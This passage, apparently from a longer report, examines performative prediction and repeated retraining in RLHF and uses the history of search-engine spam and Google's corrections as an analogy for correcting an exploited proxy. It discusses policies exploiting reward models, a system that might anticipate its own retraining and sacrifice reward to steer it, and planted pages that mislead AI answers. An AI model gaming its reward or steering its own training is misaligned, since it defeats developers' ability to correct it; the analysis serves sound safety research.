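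Developers also choose how often to deploy a new model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a trade-off in which deploying too often can shift the data enough to harm convergence, while never deploying rules out reaching a stable point.

Retraining quickly can have another disadvantage. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) compares how fast an organisation updates its rule with how fast people adapt. If the organisation is much faster, it always responds to what people are already doing, and the process converges to the outcome that would follow if people moved first. A slower organisation sees people's full response to each rule and can use it to choose between rules. This conflicts with the case for a short correction lag, which is that people keep exploiting the old rule while the organisation waits.

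Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that acts over many steps and affects both its rewards and how its environment responds to its actions. They prove that repeated optimization converges to a stable policy if the environment does not react too strongly and the objective includes a regularization term, which adds the curvature the proof needs. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own past as well as on the current policy, as when a chatbot's users adapt over several updates.

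Here too, repeated retraining can get stuck on a stable policy when better ones exist. In a small simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the initial policy chose each of four actions equally often and happened to be stable. Repeated retraining never changed it, while a method that searched for the optimum found better policies.

### Gaming or improvement

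People sometimes respond to a rule by getting better. The hotels could spend their extra money on new beds instead of fake reviews. With a = 0.5, the predictions would still settle at 20, but true quality would also rise to 20. If only half the response were real improvement, true quality would be 15. The ratings and predictions are the same in every case, so we can't use the convergence theorem to tell a good stable point from a bad one.

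*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a rule can lead people to put effort into improvement. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 marks to a pupil's exam and 2 to the homework, while an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework and nothing to the exam. If the exam counts for more than 40 per cent of the final grade, study raises the grade faster than copying.

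Changing the weights does not always work. Suppose pupils can also memorise a leaked exam paper, which adds 6 exam marks an hour. Half an hour of memorising and half an hour of copying then earn the same marks as an hour of study, so no weighting makes study the best use of time. The school would have to make cheating harder or measure something that only study improves. Developers face the same limit when they reweight a reward if the policy can raise every component as easily with an exploit as with the intended behaviour.

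The result may also depend on how long people expect to be judged. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares people who never game with people who never improve over a long series of tests. In its simulations, never gaming did better than randomly mixing gaming and improvement.

### When the feedback is strong

A stable point can exist even when retraining does not converge to it. With a = 1.2, a prediction of −50 would reproduce itself, but retraining from any nearby prediction moves away from it. Another method might find such a point, and this is easy when the model has only one parameter. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that with many parameters it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The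 problem can be this hard even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle with a mixture of models. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, they refit the model to all past outcomes instead of only the latest, and its predictions approach one half. More generally, they take the successive models of any online learner with low regret and pick one at random for each prediction. On average, no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. This holds however people respond, even if the response depends on every earlier model. But the comparison uses the recorded data, so it does not show whether gaming has inflated those data.

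A penalty on large predictions can also restore convergence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a general form of the hotel formula, where part of the outcome does not depend on the model. He calls this part the stable signal. With a penalty of strength δ, the formula becomes

next prediction = (10 + a × last prediction) / (1 + δ)

If a is positive, this converges whenever a is less than 1 + δ. With a = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions go 5, 8, 9.8 and settle at 12.5. If δ equals a, they settle at exactly 10. Raising the penalty δ to 9 would make them settle at about 1.1, which is stable but useless. Anagnostides and colleagues similarly warn that extra regularization can remove the meaningful stable points.

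Hardt shows that two refits are enough to work out the feedback. Without a penalty, the predictions started at 0 and went to 10 and then 22, so the first change was 10 and the second was 12. Dividing the second change by the first gives a = 1.2, and true quality is 22 − 1.2 × 10 = 10. This works even though retraining diverges.

The method relies on the strength of the feedback, a, staying constant. Suppose a rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as the hotels get better at faking reviews, and three successive predictions are 10, 15 and 19. The ratio of the changes is then 0.8, and the method estimates true quality at 7 instead of 10. The method also cannot remove a bias that does not depend on the model. If reviewers always add 3 points, it will estimate quality at 13.

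Hardt's main claim is that when every item has the same feedback, retraining with a suitable penalty preserves the order of the items' true qualities, even if the feedback is strong. Without a penalty, hotels with qualities of 10 and 8 settle at 20 and 16 when a is 0.5. But if the better hotel games less, with a = 0.2, it settles at 12.5, below the other hotel's 16. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, which matter for RLHF because some kinds of answer are easier to exploit than others.

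He also applies the idea to language models trained partly on their own outputs. If each round's data are 10 per cent real and 90 per cent from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real data halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the earlier data and add the same mixture each round, each further halving eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Pooling old judgments helped in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, but it could therefore slow recovery if the older judgments were distorted.

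### A reward model and its policy

In RLHF, developers refit the reward model on judgments of the policy's outputs. The distribution map therefore includes a full reinforcement learning run, which makes several of the theorem's assumptions doubtful.

A small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy. Suppose a policy originally gave two answers equally often, and their scores are nearly equal. With a KL penalty of strength 0.02, changing the gap between the scores by 0.01 can switch about 12 per cent of the outputs from one answer to the other. With a penalty of 0.5, the same change switches only 0.5 per cent. Restraining the policy between refreshes therefore makes it less sensitive to changes in the reward model, as well as helping to keep it within the validated range.

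The loss also lacks the required curvature, because adding the same number to every Bradley-Terry score leaves it unchanged. In neural networks, very different parameters can also produce the same scores. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this second problem by treating the data as dependent on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. That does not help if small changes in the scores cause large changes in the policy.

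The theorem also assumes that the same reward model always produces the same data. This fails if developers keep training the old policy, as Wolf and colleagues did in some runs, because the policy's outputs then also depend on earlier reward models. Restarting from the original policy each round comes closer to meeting the assumption, though randomness in training can still change the data.

Developers also do not see the full distribution of outputs. Perdomo and colleagues extend their theorem to finite samples, but the number of examples required per round grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each example. Ignoring constants, ten measurements and modest accuracy could require ten billion examples. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee requires far fewer, but it depends on low regret, and the standard ways of ensuring low regret assume a convex loss.

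The simplest models of strategic behaviour assume people respond only to the current rule. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers people who return many times and care about later rounds, so they might accept a worse result now to influence the next rule. Ordinary RLHF doesn't reward a policy for sacrificing reward now to influence later training, but a system that could anticipate its own retraining might do the same.

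A loop may still settle without these assumptions, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The plateau that Wolf and colleagues found after about three rounds does not prove that the loop had reached a stable point, because gains can stop while the policy keeps changing.

Developers could test for contraction directly by taking two slightly different reward models, training a policy against each from the same starting point, and refitting each reward model on judgments of its own policy's outputs. If the refitted models disagree more than the originals, retraining is amplifying small differences. The test would need several runs, since chance differences in training could also increase the disagreement.

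## What does the history of search ranking show?

Web search engines have been correcting a proxy for more than 25 years, while other people have earned money by exploiting it. The target is a list of pages useful to the person searching. Search engines can't measure usefulness directly across billions of pages, so they rank pages by proxy signals, such as the words on a page and the links to it. The optimizers are people who want their pages to rank higher, and their work is called search engine optimization (SEO).

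Some SEO helps everyone, such as giving a page an accurate title. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) calls the methods that search engines approve of "white hat" and those they try to suppress "black hat". *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites estimates that the SEO industry is worth $80 billion and that 58 per cent of a sample of more than 250,000 search results were certainly optimized.

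Ranking higher can bring a site much more traffic. The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011) reports an advertising network's finding that the first result drew about 34 per cent of the traffic from Google, twice the share of the second. At those rates, if a search sends 100,000 visitors a month to its results, moving from second place to first brings a site about 17,000 more visitors a month.

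### PageRank

Early search engines relied mainly on the words in a page. In 1998, Brin and Page reported in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that descriptions hidden in a page's code had largely failed as a signal, because site owners abused any text that readers did not see. Some companies already specialised in manipulating search engines.

Google, the search engine that Brin and Page had built, added a signal from outside the page. They treated a link as something like an academic citation. Their measure, PageRank, gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that itself has a high PageRank, and less if that page links to many others. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then

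PR(A) = (1 − d) + d · ( PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ) )

Brin and Page usually set d to 0.85. The scores depend on one another, so a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until they settle. The higher a page's PageRank, the more often it would be visited by a "random surfer", who follows a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page.

As long as every page has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. A single link from a page that scores 500 and has ten outgoing links adds 0.85 × 500/10, or 42.5.

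Links worked well at first because most people linked to pages they found worth reading, without thinking about search rankings. Each link therefore recorded a fairly independent judgment. Once Google used links to rank pages, site owners had a reason to create links to raise their own rankings.

Suppose a spammer creates 1,000 empty pages and links each of them to a page selling watches. Each empty page scores 0.15 and passes on 0.1275, so the watch page rises from 0.15 to about 128. If the watch page also links back to all 1,000 pages, the score circulates and the watch page reaches 460. It ranks far above an ordinary page, although nobody has recommended it.

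Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Link Spam Alliances* (2005) worked out the best structures for such link farms and showed that several farms could all gain by linking to each other. Their *Web Spam Taxonomy*, from the same year, said that a dramatic increase in spam had made search results worse.

Brin and Page had mentioned a possible defence, in which the surfer's random jumps lead only to a chosen page or group of pages. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". This defence would stop the farm in the example, because its pages get their score from random jumps. But a spammer could still pay a trusted site for a link.

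### Corrections from 2011 to 2024

In February 2011 the New York Times investigated why the department store J.C. Penney ranked so highly in Google searches for practically everything it sold. Thousands of seemingly unrelated sites linked to the store, and many of them contained little except links, according to Search Engine Land's *New York Times Exposes J.C. Penney Link Scheme*. After the newspaper took its findings to Google, J.C. Penney fell from first to 68th in searches for "living room furniture" within two hours one Wednesday evening. Google's demotion was quick once it acted, but the newspaper, not Google, had exposed the scheme.

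Later that month Google released Panda, which *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) describes as Google's first major publicly announced update. Panda targeted content farms, companies that produced huge numbers of shallow articles on whatever people were searching for. In April 2012 another update, Penguin, targeted bought and farmed links. This was seven years after Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina analysed link farms, though Google had acted against individual link schemes in the meantime.

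Penalizing a site for bad links creates a new exploit, because a company can buy bad links that point to a competitor's site. According to Google's current documentation, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026), when Google's systems detect spammy links, they remove any benefit the links gave. Because the links then count for nothing, a company can't use them to hurt a competitor.

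In August 2022 Google introduced its helpful content system, which targeted pages written mainly to rank well instead of to help readers. By then some spammers were taking over sites that already had a good reputation. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) reported spam on sites that had probably been sold or hijacked. It also found that magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared most often in search results, which suggested that adding a low-quality review section was profitable.

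Google addressed these exploits in March 2024 with three new spam policies, which Daily Pakistan's *Google’s New Spam Update to Shake Up Search Rankings Worldwide* (2026) explains:

- Scaled content abuse is the mass production of low-value pages to attract search traffic, whether people or machines write them.
- Expired domain abuse is using an old site's address for a new purpose in order to exploit its reputation.
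- Site reputation abuse is publishing outside material on an established site to take advantage of its ranking.

Bevendorff and colleagues had stopped collecting data in September 2023, so outsiders could see these exploits more than five months before the new policies.

This sequence resembles Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy", since spammers moved from farming links to borrowing the reputation of reputable sites. But the new exploits could also take more effort, because renting part of a newspaper's site is harder than creating 1,000 empty pages.

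Search engines can therefore hold back an exploit without eliminating it, by making it unprofitable. Suppose a spam site costs 300 dollars to set up and earns 20 dollars a day while it ranks well. If it lasts 60 days, its owner makes a profit of 900 dollars. If Google removes such sites after 10 days, the owner loses 100 dollars on each one, even though each still ranks well until it is removed.

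### How Google tests and applies corrections

Google pays thousands of outside raters to judge search results according to published guidelines. Engineers use these ratings to decide whether a proposed ranking change improves results, much as AI developers might reserve some judgments for auditing. The ratings do not directly move a page up or down. Google also tries changes on a small share of real searches and compares how people respond. Clicks are another proxy, since an appealing title can attract them to a poor page.

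Google's automated systems look for spam constantly. One of them, SpamBrain, uses AI. Google calls a notable improvement to these systems a spam update. Google's staff can also penalize a site by hand (a "manual action"), and the site's owner can ask for a review.

Google released four spam updates between March and September 2026. The first three took about 19.5 hours, two days and nearly three days to roll out, and the fourth took two weeks. These times cover only the last stage of a correction, after Google had noticed the exploits and designed the repair. Google also declined to tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of searches the June and September updates affected, so outsiders cannot judge how large those updates were.

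Mistakes take longer to undo than updates take to roll out. Google's documentation says a site may rank better once Google's systems learn, over a period of months, that it follows the rules. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) collected comments from several site owners who said they did not publish spam but had lost between 10 and 80 per cent of their traffic after the June update. Nobody has verified these complaints, and spammers would have reason to make them too. But if even some are accurate, an update that took two days could cost an honest business months of income.

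### A year of product searches

Bevendorff and colleagues made one of the few independent measurements of whether such corrections work. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches like "best headphones" and "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They did this in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in that time.

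The researchers chose product reviews because reviewers often earn a commission when readers follow their links to a shop. These affiliate links give reviewers a reason to spend money on ranking highly instead of on testing products. For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that matches words in a fixed collection of popular pages.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
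|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

ChatNoir's figures may be lower because nobody tries to exploit its ranking method. But ChatNoir also returned fewer reviews of any kind (39 per cent of its results, against 54 per cent of Startpage's), so the comparison probably overstates this effect.

Affiliate links in the most heavily commercial Startpage results dropped sharply after September 2022, while those on Bing and DuckDuckGo kept increasing until about January. This difference suggests that Google's updates caused the drop. Smaller drops followed Google's updates in February and April. Many spam sites disappeared within two weeks of an update, but pages with affiliate links slowly regained their places between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the benefit was mostly short-lived and that search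 engines seem to be losing to spammers.

Their data also support a more favourable reading. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning, which Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* emphasises. Bing cut affiliate links on its most commercial pages by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023, though they remained common.

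Meanwhile, the text of the results became steadily more repetitive on every engine. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of different words on a page by the total number of words. They take the falling ratio as a sign that overall quality may not have improved even where spam decreased. The measure is rough because it also falls when pages get longer, and the researchers didn't ask readers whether the pages had helped them.

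Even experts found quality hard to judge. Two of the researchers independently sorted the sites that appeared most often into types such as magazines, review farms and spam, and they agreed only about three quarters of the time.

The study covers one year and a kind of search with unusually strong commercial pressure, so it can't show how search as a whole has changed. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a different set of searches over a later period. Google completed three core updates, which revise its general ranking system, and two spam updates during that study. None of them had a large effect on the average quality of the sites in the results, although the paper warns that an average may hide changes in some kinds of search. Yet only 36 per cent of the pages that Google returned for a given search in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024.

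### Machine-written pages and AI answers

Language models have made it much cheaper to fill a site with readable text. In the earlier example, if a spam site cost 100 dollars instead of 300, its owner would make 100 dollars even if Google removed it after 10 days. Google would have to remove the site in under five days to make the exploit unprofitable again. When an exploit becomes cheaper, search engines therefore need to correct it sooner to deter spammers as much as before.

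Optimizers now also try to influence AI-written answers, including the summaries Google shows for some searches and the replies of chatbots that search the web. This is known as generative engine optimization. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a network built for this purpose, explains how this practice differs from older search spam. Spammers used to need people to visit a page, and usually had to run or break into websites and build links to them. Now an AI system can read a planted page and repeat its claims to someone who never opens it and so is less likely to notice that the page looks untrustworthy.

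Topics with few sources may be especially vulnerable. *GEOHunter* cites a hypothesis that AI assistants repeat poor sources partly because little else is available. Google extended its spam policies to its AI answers in May 2026, but it is too early to know how well this correction works.

Google may also be making its rankings harder to study. Optimizers use rank trackers, services that run searches automatically and record where each site appears. *User First Intelligence* (2026) relays trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown suspected trackers altered results, replacing the sites they were following with social media and forum sites. One tracker found this on 8 per cent of its pages, and the SEO company Ahrefs put the share at 5 to 20 per cent, depending on the provider. False results make it harder for optimizers to learn which changes to a site work, though they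 can partly compensate by collecting more data. False results could also mislead independent researchers who collect results automatically, as Bevendorff and colleagues did.

### Who bears the cost of a correction?

The policy on site reputation abuse led to a dispute with European publishers. Suppose a respected newspaper lets another company run a loan comparison section on its site. The section may rank highly because of the newspaper's journalism, even if its comparisons are poor. Google treated such sections as spam and demoted them. Publishers complained, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law that limits the power of large technology companies. According to Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), the Commission considered content from commercial partners a common and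 legitimate way for publishers to earn money.

Google faced a possible fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It announced that from 30 August 2026 manual actions under this policy would no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). A Commission spokesman said the old policy had "unfairly penalised publishers and other business users", according to Reuters' *Alphabet's Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google maintains that its spam rules keep manipulated and low-quality content out of the results, ExtraDienst's *Google passt Spam-Regeln in Europa an* reports.

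In Europe, Google can now separate a section like the loan comparisons from the rest of the newspaper's site and, over time, rank it without the benefit of the newspaper's reputation. Google treats spammy links in a similar way, removing the advantage without adding a penalty. mobiFlip's *Google lockert Spam-Maßnahmen in Europa* (2026) warns that poor content could stay prominent at first and that nobody yet knows whether the new method will work.

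The old rule still applies outside the European Economic Area (EEA), so the same page can appear in search results in Berlin but not in Boston (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*). This gives researchers an unusual chance to measure what a correction does. They could run the same searches in both places and ask people who don't know where the results came from to judge them.

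The disagreement is partly about the target. A searcher wants the best loan comparison, and a publisher wants income that may pay for journalism. More accurate ranking signals would not settle how much weight each interest deserves. Google also has its own interests. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a separate decision that fined the company 460 million euros and imposed orders on nine of its services. Outsiders have reason to check the decisions of an organisation that corrects a proxy while competing with those the proxy measures.

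### Has correction worked?

Some of the history of search ranking supports continual correction. Hidden page descriptions, which search engines could not correct, became nearly worthless for ranking within a few years. Links still carry information after more than two decades of people farming and buying them, because Google kept changing which ones it counted. Google's results also contained less spam than those of Bing and DuckDuckGo, even though Google was probably the most valuable engine to exploit.

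Continued use is weaker evidence. People still search with Google billions of times a day, but they may do so out of habit or because it came with their phone. *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) quotes a web search executive who called the results the worst of a 14-year career. That is one person's impression, and no one has a consistent measurement of search quality from 1998 onward that could confirm or refute it. Such a measurement would need archived results from every period and judges who applied the same standard to all of them.

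Continual correction seems to have kept search rankings from diverging ever further from page quality, as they would have under a fixed proxy. Rankings still need further work to stay accurate, and spam regained ground between updates. The record also does not rule out a slow decline in qualities that ranking signals do not capture, such as whether a reviewer has actually tested the product.

### How closely does search resemble AI training?

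Search has many optimizers, and most of them are weak. Each site owner has a limited budget and competes with the others for the same few top positions. A new exploit usually starts on some sites and spreads, which gives Google time to notice it. In RLHF, a single policy produces all the outputs, so an exploit it learns can appear in millions of conversations at once. But developers can pause the policy's training, return it to an earlier version or examine its internal states, and Google can't do any of this to spammers.

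Site owners also get much less information about the proxy than a policy in training does. Google publishes advice for them but keeps the details of its ranking secret, so they have to infer what works from changes in their pages' positions. Someone who checks one page's rank every day gets 365 readings a year. In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the policy received more than 100,000 scores in 200 training steps. A reward model that could withstand only as much pressure as one site owner puts on Google's ranking might therefore fail very quickly in training.

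Most mistakes in search are easy to reverse, though some cause lasting harm, such as when someone follows bad medical advice. A person who opens a useless page can try another, and Google can reorder its results within hours. The history of search therefore supports Christiano's argument about low-stakes decisions, but it provides little evidence about systems whose first serious mistake could be permanent.

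Users also provide a check that does not depend on Google's own measurements. They can often tell whether a page answered their question, and they can switch engines if results get worse. This check is weaker when one engine dominates the market or when users can't recognise a bad answer. Users put the same kind of pressure on AI products, but the GPT-4o update showed that their immediate reactions can also push a system away from its target.

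A search company wants advertising revenue as well as useful results, and Brin and Page saw in 1998 that these goals conflict. On their prototype, a top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They doubted that an engine paid to show phone advertisements could justify such a result to its advertisers, and predicted that engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and away from users. They also pointed out that a better search engine leaves people with less need for advertisements.

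This makes the record harder to interpret. If results have become worse, Google may have tried to correct its ranking and failed, or it may have accepted lower quality in return for revenue. Outsiders would face the same uncertainty about a chatbot if its developers kept correcting its reward model but chose between versions by subscriptions or hours of use.
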